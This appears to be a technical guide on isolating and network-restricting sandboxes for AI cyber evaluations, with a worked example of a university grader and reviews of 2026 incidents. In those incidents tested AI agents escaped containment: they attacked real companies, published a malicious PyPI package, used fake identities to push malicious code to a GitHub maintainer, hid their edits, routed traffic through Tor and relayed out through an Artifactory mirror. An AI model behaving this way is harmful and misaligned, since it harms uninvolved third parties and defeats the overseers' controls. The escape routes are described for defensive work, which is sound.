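Each evaluation run should have its own credentials, so that the host can trace and cancel them separately. They should grant only the access the task needs, a principle known as least privilege, which OpenAI calls as vital as ever. At Hugging Face, one agent obtained temporary credentials for a production machine and could read information about that machine, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Least privilege fails when many secrets are kept together. According to Dubach, Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents read one object that held 136 keys.

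Credentials should also expire soon after the run. Expiry does not help if an intruder has the signing key, the secret a service uses to make its tokens, because the intruder can make new ones. On 19 July, agents running on another OpenAI model found signing material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory and used it to become administrators again. After an intrusion, the host therefore has to replace signing keys as well as the tokens made with them.

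Credentials are best kept out of the sandbox wherever possible. A framework such as Inspect calls the model from outside the sandbox, so the model key can stay outside too. A trusted program can copy the task files in before the run and collect the results afterwards. Code in a Modal Sandbox cannot use the customer's other resources on the platform by default, while code in a Modal Function can, so submitted code belongs in a Sandbox. If an agent has to submit its own answers, it can hold a key that works for only one task and expires when the run ends.

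### The university group's grader

The doctoral student in the invented example can start with the group's own runs, which need no public endpoint. Only the dozen outside teams need one, and the student can issue keys to that many teams by hand. Each team gets a key that expires at the end of a test round, and the team's harness holds it so that the agent never sees it. An address allowlist is worth adding for teams with fixed addresses. One student cannot realistically review every entry by hand.

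Every submission should get a fresh sandbox, which the grader destroys after ten minutes, and every team should have a daily limit. Since nobody watches the service at weekends, the student can also close it from Friday evening to Monday morning. Some teams will complain, but nobody can use the grader as a base while it is off, and the July agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on a Saturday.

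The key for the developer's service needs the most care, because anyone who stole it could use a model with its cyber filters off for free. The student should set a spending cap on this key and keep it on the machine that runs the harness, never in a sandbox. The group can download its dataset once and then revoke the token used for the download. The private reference solutions do not need to be on the grader, since grading does not use them.

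All this might take the student a few days. It would keep strangers out, but an outside team's agent could still misuse the grader through a valid submission. The harm it could do in ten minutes would depend on what the sandbox can reach.

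## Tests by outside evaluators that reached real systems

Agents can do harm even when no outsider can enter their sandbox, if they can reach systems outside it. In 2026, agents being tested by two outside evaluators acted against real companies and people over the internet, which was already open to them in both cases. The evaluators were Irregular, a security startup that tests models for developers before release, and AISI.

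### What Anthropic found in its records

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its test records for agents that had reached the internet from environments it believed were sealed. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had found three incidents by the next day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. All six runs took place in environments from Irregular. They affected three organisations, one of them in four runs.

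Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise in which the model had to steal a secret string, as in ExploitGym. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the internet was in fact reachable. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company noticed the open connection before the review. The cyber filters were off, for the usual reason, and the prompts didn't limit where the agent could look for the flag.

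The route to the internet differed between exercises, according to Anthropic's longer assessment in September. Claude Opus 4.7 had a direct connection from its container. Claude Mythos 5 got online using credentials it found inside the exercise. An unreleased research model went through the machines it was supposed to attack, which had their own internet access. A quick connection test from the agent's container would probably have caught only the first route.

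Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its assigned target without finding the flag. It then searched more widely and came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It recognised in its reasoning that the website was real but attacked it anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and the site was reachable. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded every user's email address, copied chat histories and deleted an account. All four runs of this exercise went much the same way, and the model did not stop in any of them on the grounds that the target was real.

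During its exercise, Mythos 5 read a document about an employee who regularly installed a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software comes. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name. Early on it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet around it was simulated and never seriously reconsidered. It went to great lengths to open a PyPI account, including looking for money to pay for a phone number. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real machines. One of them was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get into the company's database.

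The research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded it was a sealed replica. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it finally recognised that the company was real, it declared the company out of scope and stopped.

In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models was the one that had stopped. It was much less optimistic in September. Researchers had replayed the run many times from the moment of recognition, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, so its stopping in the original run was probably luck.

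The earliest of these runs dated to April, so three months had passed before anyone noticed. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't detected anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target by creating a conflict between two network addresses. It tried to quit, but the quit command was broken. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. This brought the total to four incidents across seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

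### Irregular's other customers

OpenAI (2026) disclosed an incident of its own on 4 August, six days after Irregular told the company about it. The agent again believed that it had no internet access, and the name of its fictional target matched a real domain. It broke into the real website through a basic flaw, then found and used credentials for operating the site. OpenAI did not name the model. CyberScoop lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved, but OpenAI, in its post, connects that model only with the separate incident at AISI.

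Less is known about Meta's case. According to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026), Meta confirmed that an evaluator's mistake gave its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access and that the model exploited a weakness at a company Meta did not name. The claim that the model also altered that company's internal environment comes from the news site The Information rather than Meta. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) identifies the evaluator as Irregular.

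Irregular gave its own explanation in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, also in August. Its engineers had invented a company name for an exercise about a malicious employee. They normally check that such a name is not in use, but this time they missed a little-known domain that used it. Models from several customers then attacked the site, so Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's model probably broke into the same website. Anthropic found user names there, such as "ctf@example.com", that it suspects other AI agents had left behind.

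Irregular and Anthropic disagree about how widespread the problem was. Irregular traces it to a single evaluation scenario and regards the later disclosures as the same issue its customer reported on 30 July. Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each incident. Irregular's explanation fits the name clash well but can't explain a malicious package on PyPI or an attack on strangers whose machines happened to be near a dead target. Anthropic has also published a transcript of the PyPI run, which is more reason to trust its account on this point.

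A press article, *The AI safety test is becoming a safety risk*, names the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies whose models got out of their test environments. It attributes the tests to several organisations, including Irregular, but does not link Moonshot to Irregular. Irregular doesn't mention Moonshot, and OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, lists only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Without a statement from Moonshot or its evaluator, Moonshot's case doesn't belong among Irregular's.

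### AISI's open internet access

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI counted 19 actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

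In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code.

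None of these attempts worked. A maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that several attempts had come close, and that people's vigilance had stopped them when no technical barrier would have.

Agents in separate runs also found each other. One left public messages on GitHub that offered to cooperate and explained how to reuse accounts it had created, and later agents reused those accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public. AISI had put its agents in virtual machines, which kept them out of its other systems, and none tried to break out. But agents that can reach the same public websites can work together without breaking out, much as OpenAI's agents did through their package mirror.

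AISI noticed these actions on 28 July, three days after the first one. Its security staff saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. Later that day, Pinsent Masons reports, the institute cut off all users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency. Detection took some luck, because the alert came from general network monitoring, and an agent that had used only ordinary connections might have gone unnoticed for longer.

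### Three kinds of failure

In these cases an evaluator had either left a path open by mistake or opened one on purpose. In OpenAI's own tests, its agents instead broke a barrier by exploiting flaws in the package mirror, so the two kinds of failure need different repairs.

| Failure | Case | What the evaluator intended | Most direct repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path left open by mistake | Irregular | No internet access | Test every connection before the run |
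| Path opened on purpose | AISI | Internet access for downloading tools | Limit the destinations and watch the traffic |
| Barrier broken | OpenAI | Access to software packages only | Fix the flaw and put a second barrier behind the first |

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk quoted in *The AI safety test is becoming a safety risk*, thinks that test environments are not keeping pace with what models can do. That fits OpenAI's case, where agents used a flaw nobody knew about. It fits Irregular's case less well, because the connection was open and the models got into their victims' systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Still, more capable models made the open connection more dangerous, because a weaker agent would have stopped long before action 1,800. AISI admits that it had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that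 judgment quickly enough.

Some cases are harder to classify as either an open path or a broken barrier. Mythos 5 got onto the internet at Irregular using credentials it found in the exercise. Anthropic counts this as an open path, but an evaluator who meant to seal the environment could reasonably call it a weak barrier that the agent got past. The July intrusion combined a broken barrier at OpenAI with an open path on Modal.

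### How often this happens

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one incident in 10,000 runs would be about 35% (1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^10,000). The invented university group, with 500 tasks, would face about a 2% risk each time it ran the whole test.

This estimate is weak, partly because the runs were not independent. Four of the six attacked the same company for the same reason. Counting incidents instead of runs gives three in 141,006 runs, which lowers the chance for 10,000 runs to about 19%. Three incidents are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. If they occurred at random, a standard 95% confidence interval would put the chance for 10,000 runs between about 4% and 46%.

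The setups also varied widely. All of Anthropic's incidents came from one partner's environments, so an average over all the runs it reviewed probably understates the risk there and overstates it elsewhere. Run length matters too, since these runs involved 10 to 34 hours of work each and the models often turned to outside systems only late in a run. Irregular reports an incident rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 "advanced simulations", a different set of tests. At exactly that rate, the chance of at least one incident in 10,000 runs would be 63%.

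The setup can matter a lot. In AISI's tests, 10 of 122 runs (about one in 12) included unsanctioned actions, and for Mythos 5 alone the rate was about one in five. These rates are not strictly comparable with Anthropic's, because AISI counted failed attempts while Anthropic counted break-ins. At AISI's overall rate, a batch of ten runs would be more likely than not to include at least one with unsanctioned actions. The university group's sandboxes have open internet access, as AISI's did, so the 2% figure is little reassurance for its doctoral student.

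Finally, the count includes only detected cases. The January run was not among the 141,006, so it cannot simply be added to the six, but it shows that Anthropic's first search missed a serious case. Evaluators who keep poor records, or never search them, will report no incidents.

### Faulty setup or faulty model

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developer intends. There is a good case for this view. Anthropic had told the models to attack, falsely said they had no internet access, and set no boundaries. A model in that position has some reason to think a real company's website is a prop, because such exercises often contain realistic details. In two of the incidents, the assigned target had also stopped working, so the models could make progress only by going outside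 the test environment. Irregular adds that the misnamed site was so poorly secured that most leading models could have broken into it.

Anthropic's later experiments support part of this case, since small fixes to the setup changed what the models did. When researchers told the research model it could quit without penalty if its environment failed, it quit in every replay within four turns of losing its target. Opus 4.7 acted against the real website in about 69% of unaltered replays. A notice on the site prohibiting access cut this to about 23%, and the remaining cases were mostly harmless reading. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

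The evidence for faulty model behaviour comes mainly from Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the results it had received during the PyPI run, one at a time, and the copies classified 79% of them as evidence of a real system. During the run itself, the model clearly reached that conclusion about 1% of the time. The researchers then edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real. When the model was about to commit to its plan, it acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays with the edits, up from about 11% without them. It still took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, with or without the edits. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

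If a false belief had been driving Mythos 5, correcting it should have changed the model's behaviour much more than this. Anthropic therefore revised its view in September. It now describes its models' failings as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It also regrets having inferred what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed.

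AISI's researchers reached a similar conclusion about their own incident after rebuilding the evaluation as a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). In the simulation, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. Faulty setup does not fully explain AISI's incident either. AISI had misconfigured some prompts, which led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution, but agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed.

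A model that says its surroundings are simulated is right when it is in a replica, so its behaviour there may not carry over to the real internet, where the same claim would be wrong. This weakness is hard to remove from the experiments, and it also affects claims of progress. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they can tell they are being tested. However, in September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

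Both explanations hold up, since the setup explains how the agents could reach strangers and the models' behaviour explains what they did to them. An evaluator can repair only the setup, but the models' behaviour shows why instructions cannot replace technical barriers. Researchers reminded Mythos 5, at points close to its harmful actions, to touch only the systems named in its task. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% after three more turns of its own work. In its October account, AISI (2026) likewise holds that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

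### What changed before testing resumed

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, more briefly, its own cyber evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since added a classifier that checks each action the model requests. If the model is trying to break out, or has unexpectedly got internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest cyber tests to stronger isolation. It searched recent internal tests and found more misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, but none of these had led to a break-in elsewhere.

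Outside evaluators that test unreleased Claude models with reduced cyber filters must now commit to certain practices. The sandbox should have no internet access by default, and its only outside connection should be to the model. The evaluator should keep the model key outside the sandbox and verify all of this before every evaluation. Before the real runs begin, the evaluator should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.

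Several of the practices address specific mistakes made in the incidents. Evaluators should confirm that each task is solvable, since agents whose target does not work tend to look for another one. The prompt should state which targets and actions are in scope, and it should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if someone has left a connection open. In that case, a statement such as "You do not have internet access" would be false and would give the model a reason to think that whatever it reaches is simulated. Evaluators should also track the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, using a monitor that is given the scope and ends any run that goes beyond it.

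Anthropic tested its new tools on the old transcripts, and its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But some monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's arguments that everything was simulated misled them too. A host that can run only one monitor would do better to watch actions and network traffic, which do not depend on how the model describes what it is doing.

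Irregular disabled the exercise with the misnamed company and promised to recheck invented names before each run, since someone can register a matching domain at any time. It also plans to agree on each exercise's setup with its customers in writing, which should help prevent another misunderstanding like the original one. However, Irregular normally has only 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations, which leaves little time for checks. Anthropic is treating the repairs as if it alone were responsible, but that does not settle who is liable.

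AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and worked on its security with help from the NCSC. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI has tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run and reassessed how it designs them. Staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer AISI's standard. AISI has resumed most of its evaluations.

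Neither organisation has ruled out internet access altogether. Irregular argues that some tests need it, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may understate what a model could do. Anthropic will consider such tests of its unreleased models case by case, and will work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

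## Choosing and testing what a sandbox may reach

An evaluator can choose among several arrangements between a sealed sandbox and unrestricted internet access, and most tests need far less access than providers supply by default. Vercel's sandboxes, like Modal's, start with unrestricted access to the public internet, according to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*. Stronger isolation from the host machine does not restrict that access, as Tuttle points out in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (2026).

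### No network

In the strictest arrangement, the evaluator puts everything the task needs into the sandbox's image (the saved disk contents from which each run starts) and cuts off the network before the agent begins. Vercel's customers can start a sandbox with internet access, fetch what they need and then, without restarting the sandbox, switch to a policy that refuses all outbound connections. The agent can still work because the model runs outside the sandbox.

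A sealed sandbox suits tests such as CyberGym, whose materials the evaluator can list in advance. The main resource it needs is storage. It can't be used to test how well an agent researches a target on the web.

A sandbox that a provider describes as isolated may still have some network access. Before a program contacts a website, it asks a name server to translate the site's name into a numerical address. This lookup can travel on to servers outside the provider's network, and code can use it to carry data. In September 2025 the security firm BeyondTrust told Amazon's cloud division, AWS, that the "Sandbox mode" of one of AWS's agent products still allowed lookups. According to VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*, AWS deployed a fix on 1 November and later withdrew it. AWS then changed the documentation to make clear that the mode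 permits lookups, and recommended a different mode to customers who need stricter isolation. Vercel's strictest policy does block lookups, so customers can't assume that similar labels mean the same thing across providers.

A sealed network can also make a task impossible. On 8 May, OpenAI mistakenly gave an agent a spreadsheet task that referred to Google Drive files the agent could not reach. The agent kept looking for the files and tried to get the package mirror to fetch them. The attempt failed, but OpenAI later found that its models were especially likely to probe their surroundings when the tools or internet access they expected did not work. Evaluators should therefore run each task's reference solution in the sealed sandbox before the test to confirm that the task can still be solved.

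### A frozen package mirror

In some tests the agent chooses its own software libraries, and the evaluator cannot predict all of them. The evaluator can handle this with a frozen mirror, a large set of packages copied on a chosen date. The mirror sits on a server beside the sandboxes that has no internet connection, and the sandboxes can reach only that server. This is enough for most tests in which an agent builds, repairs or extends software, and it makes results easier to reproduce because every run gets the same package versions.

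Many of a package mirror's failures are ordinary. A package may be missing, or the evaluator may have copied a malicious one before anyone knew it was malicious. The more serious risk is that the mirror is a complicated program that every agent can send requests to.

OpenAI's mirror fetched packages from public sources on request instead of holding a frozen set, so it had an internet connection that the sandboxes lacked. On 26 May agents used a flaw in the mirror's software, Artifactory, to make it send requests to outside addresses of their choosing, a type of failure called server-side request forgery. When OpenAI rebuilt the mirror in early July, it blocked the functions that agents had misused and limited the types of request they could send. On 6 July the rebuilt mirror rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. About 35 hours later an agent got through using a separate, previously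 unknown flaw.

On 9 July, an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got out indirectly, through the mirror.

The agents could also leave content on the mirror for others to find. They exchanged messages there, and one agent made a container image and got the mirror to store it under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. Any sandbox that requested the trusted image could then have run the substitute, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. The agents would have had far fewer ways to misuse a mirror that they could read but not change, and that could not fetch anything new.

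OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog, Artifactory's developer, and helped to check the patches. On 20 July, as part of its response, it blocked outbound access for all workloads in its research sandboxes, along with their access to Artifactory. It later removed Artifactory from that environment altogether. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, partly to harden its research environments and have people try to break into them.

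The longer-term plan that OpenAI published in August restores some connections, but only to approved destinations. High-risk workloads must not have internet access, either directly or through another connected system. They are subject to two separate layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one across the whole cluster of machines. According to SecurityWeek, the aim is that taking over one workload should not be enough to open a route to the internet or to internal networks. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries. On 19 July, agents had created new connection points in OpenAI's cloud account that might have exposed some internal systems to internet traffic.

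### A simulated internet

An evaluator can also connect the sandbox to a private network that imitates part of the internet. A local name server answers each lookup with an address inside that network, where other machines simulate websites, mail servers, package sites and fictional companies. An agent can then research a target, send messages and publish software without reaching a real person. This lets the evaluator test a whole attack, which is not possible with a sealed sandbox or a package mirror.

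Building such a network takes a lot of work, and it will always have gaps. An agent that requests a page nobody has copied gets an error and may conclude that it is in a replica. If that changes its behaviour, the test measures the wrong thing. It is more dangerous if the underlying network has a real connection, because an invented company name can then lead to a real company, as happened at Irregular. A simulation does not block outside connections by itself, so it has to run on a sealed network.

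Stored copies of real web pages are a cheaper substitute. OpenAI's WebCache service gave some workloads centrally controlled access to web content. In May, agents used it to create repositories on Hugging Face, and used Hugging Face's hosting to build a relay to other sites. The service evidently passed some requests to live websites, so it carried the risks of a real connection. Under OpenAI's new rules, high-risk workloads may use only a cached service, and other workloads need case-by-case approval, including for live fetching.

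### An allowlist through a filtering proxy

A filtering proxy sits between the sandbox and the real internet and allows only connections that are on an allowlist. This suits tests that need a few live services, such as a code repository or a model developer's service. It also lets the evaluator keep keys out of the sandbox. On Vercel and Cloudflare, the customer can have the provider's software add a key to a request after it leaves the sandbox, so the agent can use a service without holding a key it could leak.

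A proxy restricts a program only if the program cannot bypass it. AISI tested whether an agent could work out whose sandbox it was in. Staff introduced a proxy to hide the institute's internal addresses, but the agent connected directly to outside services and identified AISI from the information they returned. Vercel runs its filter on the host machine and redirects outbound connections and name lookups through it, so even code with full administrator rights inside the microVM should not be able to turn it off.

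Encryption limits what a filter can check. Vercel's filter normally reads only the site name that a connection declares before encryption starts. Large hosting companies serve many sites from the same machines, so the encrypted part of a request can ask for a different site from the one declared. Vercel acknowledges this limit and advises customers to allow only narrow, single-purpose names, or to have the filter decrypt traffic for chosen sites and enforce the name there. Cloudflare (2026) also intercepts encrypted web traffic, using a certificate authority unique to each sandbox. Decryption gives the customer control over individual requests, but it also lets the filter read their contents, which makes the filter a more valuable target for attackers.

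Filtering rules can also combine in ways their author didn't expect. Vercel's firewall lets a customer list permitted site names and permitted ranges of IP addresses, but the list of names does not restrict the ranges. If a range covers every address, code can reach the whole internet. If the customer permits only address ranges, code can still look up any site name and use the lookups to send out data. A rule that applies to certain requests to a site lets other requests to that site through unless the customer adds a final rule to reject them. Vercel documents all of this, but a busy researcher could easily miss it.

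Some sites make poor allowlist entries because anyone can post on them. The July agents used public datasets to pass instructions and collect results on Hugging Face, which an evaluator might reasonably permit so that agents can download a dataset. Downloading the dataset beforehand is safer. If the sandbox needs the live site, the proxy should permit only downloads from named repositories.

### The Vercel Sandbox flaw

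On 12 October 2026, AIR, an AI security startup, reported that code inside Vercel Sandbox could get data past the allowlist. The fault involved the checking of digital certificates, which servers use to prove their identity. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, explains that data could leave through an approved server, which would then contact an unapproved one. The sandbox never contacted the unapproved server, so its traffic looked normal. An agent confined to a short allowlist could therefore have leaked any secrets it could access.

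AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but it could not rule this out, and the flaw seemed to have existed for a long time. There was no patch when the report came out. AIR's technology chief, Niv Hoffman, said Vercel had asked for time and was still unsure how to fix the flaw. A customer who cannot wait for a fix can reduce the risk by using the policy that denies all outbound traffic, which leaves no approved server for the data to pass through, and by keeping secrets out of the sandbox, which leaves less to steal.

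In both the Vercel and OpenAI cases, the outbound filter could block a direct connection to a forbidden destination while a permitted server made that connection instead. Every permitted service is therefore part of the sandbox's boundary. Tuttle, writing for Vercel two months before AIR's report, made the same point about sandboxes in general and named a package service turned into a relay as one way containment fails.

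A short allowlist can still allow broad access. GitLab (2026) describes OpenAI's mirror as "the one service on its allowlist", and the agents reached the internet through it. For each entry, the evaluator should find out what the service can connect to, whether a user can make it send requests, whether it stores anything that other users can read, and who repairs it. If any of this is unknown, the evaluator should remove the entry until it is established.

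### Open access under supervision

The loosest arrangement gives the agent an ordinary internet connection and relies on people and monitoring software to stop it if it goes out of scope. This allows any test, including those where the agent must find unfamiliar tools or deal with changing websites. AISI was using this arrangement in July, when its agents acted against real people.

Supervision usually shortens an incident without preventing it. A message to a stranger or an upload to a public site takes seconds, so someone who reads an alert half an hour later can only limit the damage. Prevention requires a monitor that checks each action before it runs. The evaluator also needs a way to stop everything at once. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures in advance. Supervision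 also requires someone to be on duty while the agents work.

### Checking the network before each run

A statement that the network is closed, whether in a contract, a provider's documentation or the model's instructions, records what someone intended or believed. The settings and software in place at the time determine whether a connection succeeds, and they can differ from the statement without anybody noticing, as they did at Irregular.

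Instructing a model to stay within bounds has some value. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production instructions and harness cut its models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. But about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a hundredfold cut would still leave about seven. The Australian guidance also warns organisations not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

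An evaluator has to try using the network to find out whether it is closed. The following procedure would suit a customer on rented machines.

1. Before the test, write down which destinations each machine should be able to reach. Include the machines that the agent will attack, since they may have connections of their own.
2. Before every run, start each image with the same settings the agent will get and try to connect from inside it. Try a public website by name and by numerical address, a name lookup on its own, an unencrypted connection and the provider's internal addresses. Use administrator rights, because an agent may obtain them.
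3. Try the permitted services too. They should respond to proper requests and refuse to fetch anything from elsewhere.
4. Confirm the results from outside. Aim some of the attempts at a server that the evaluator controls, and check that nothing arrives there. Then check the records of the proxy and the mirror for connections that they made themselves.
5. Start the run only if every result matches the list. If the check crashes or gives no answer, treat that as a failure.
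6. Repeat the whole check after any change to the image, the network settings or a permitted service, and at intervals during long runs.

The outside check matters because a failed connection looks the same from inside the sandbox whether the firewall blocked the request or only the reply, and if it blocked only the reply, data can still get out. The records of permitted services matter in cases like the Vercel flaw, where the sandbox's own traffic shows no sign of the problem.

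The AWS case is a good reason to repeat the check. A customer who tested name lookups soon after the fix of 1 November 2025 and never again would not have known that AWS later withdrew the fix. OpenAI also concludes that its own systems need repeated checks, because several unrelated changes over days or weeks can together open a gap. It is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls still work.

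The system should automatically block the run until the check passes. If the check only sends a warning, somebody has to read it and be willing to delay the experiment, which they may not be when a deadline is near. A 30-second check would add less than 1% to a 70-minute task, the average for GPT-5.5 in ExploitGym. The run should also stop if a permitted service does not respond.

A simple connection test can't find an unknown flaw. OpenAI's rebuilt mirror would have passed one on 6 July, when it blocked all three attempts to reach the outside. A test of sealed access should therefore include a supervised escape attempt by a capable agent, as Anthropic now requires of its outside evaluators. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses in the same way. Such an escape attempt takes longer than a connection test, so a small group might run one once for each new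 setup and rely on connection tests in between.

### Realism against containment

After the summer's incidents, security specialists began debating whether test sandboxes should have more internet access. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) notes that more access would be a major shift, because technology companies have isolated their sandboxes for a generation to stop malware and other software from doing damage outside.

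The case for access is that a sealed test may make a model look weaker than it is, which could lead the developer to release it with safeguards that are too weak. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, wants tests "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". A bad estimate could also harm people who have no part in the test, possibly many more than any single test run could.

TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) cautions that Irregular has an interest in this debate, because its own misconfigurations let models reach the internet. Lahav may still be right, but Irregular itself attributes most of the problems it found to its controls on internet access. Federico Charosky, who founded the security firm Quorum Cyber, argues that models are already being tested on the internet, "intentionally or not", and that the damage is done. This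 is a weak reason to continue, because past accidents do not reduce the loss to the next company affected, which has not agreed to take part.

The case for containment begins with that lack of consent. A stranger bears the risk so that the evaluator can get a more realistic result. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, says there may also be victims nobody knows about. If so, evaluators who weigh realism against only the known incidents are underestimating the harm.

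Internet access can also make a measurement worse. If an agent finds an ExploitGym solution online, for instance, its score is poor evidence of whether it can build an attack. Real attackers look things up too, so an evaluator has to decide whether to test the model's own ability or what it can achieve with every available resource. Only the second kind of test needs anything like the open internet.

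Containment should therefore be the default, and an evaluator who wants more access should have to show what the test would lose without it. One way to show this is to run the tasks in a simulation first and identify those that fail for lack of a real service. The evaluator can then consider access to that service alone, which is much easier to judge than access to the whole internet. Open access should be limited to organisations that can block harmful actions as they happen and have staff on duty throughout, which few customers who rent sandboxes by the hour could do.

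### What the university group needs

The invented university group's sandboxes can still reach any address on the internet, but its tasks need very little of this.

| Need | Permitted destinations | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the images | Public package sites, before any agent or submitted code runs | A malicious package enters an image |
| Run the group's own agents | None from the sandbox | The agent exploits the isolation layer or the framework |
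| Let agents install extra packages in a few tasks | A frozen, read-only mirror | The agent exploits the mirror's software |
| Grade outside teams' code | None; the grader copies files in and results out | A submission attacks the program that reads its results |
| Contact the model | The developer's service, from the harness machine only | An intruder on that machine uses the key |

The student can prepare the images once, with the old and repaired programs already built, and then deny all outbound access. If only a few tasks need extra packages, installing them in advance may be simpler than running a mirror. If a task does use a mirror, each run should have its own copy so that agents cannot leave anything there for each other.

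If some tasks turn out to need a live website, the student should rewrite or drop them, since the benchmark can do without a handful of its 500 tasks. The harness can run the network check first and cancel the run if the check fails, which also protects runs on weekends when nobody is watching.

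## Separating the sandbox from other customers

Network rules control only what a sandbox can contact. The isolation layer is meant to protect the machine the sandbox runs on and the other customers using that machine.

### Why customers share machines

Providers call customers who share a machine "tenants". Sharing keeps prices down because agent tests use hardware unevenly. A sandbox sits mostly idle while the model generates its next command, and then it may need several processors at once to compile a program. At ExploitGym's four cores and 8 GB per agent, a server with 128 cores and 256 GB could hold 32 agents, and more if the provider assumes they won't all be busy at once. A small research group might need 32 sandboxes for an afternoon and none for the next two weeks, so it would waste most of its money if it had to rent the whole server.

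An agent test is a riskier neighbour than an ordinary website, because it runs unreviewed code that may be meant to attack something.

Even within a single account, an evaluator who runs hundreds of agents at once or grades code from several teams has to isolate those runs from each other, for the same reasons that a provider isolates its customers.

### What tenants still share under each layer

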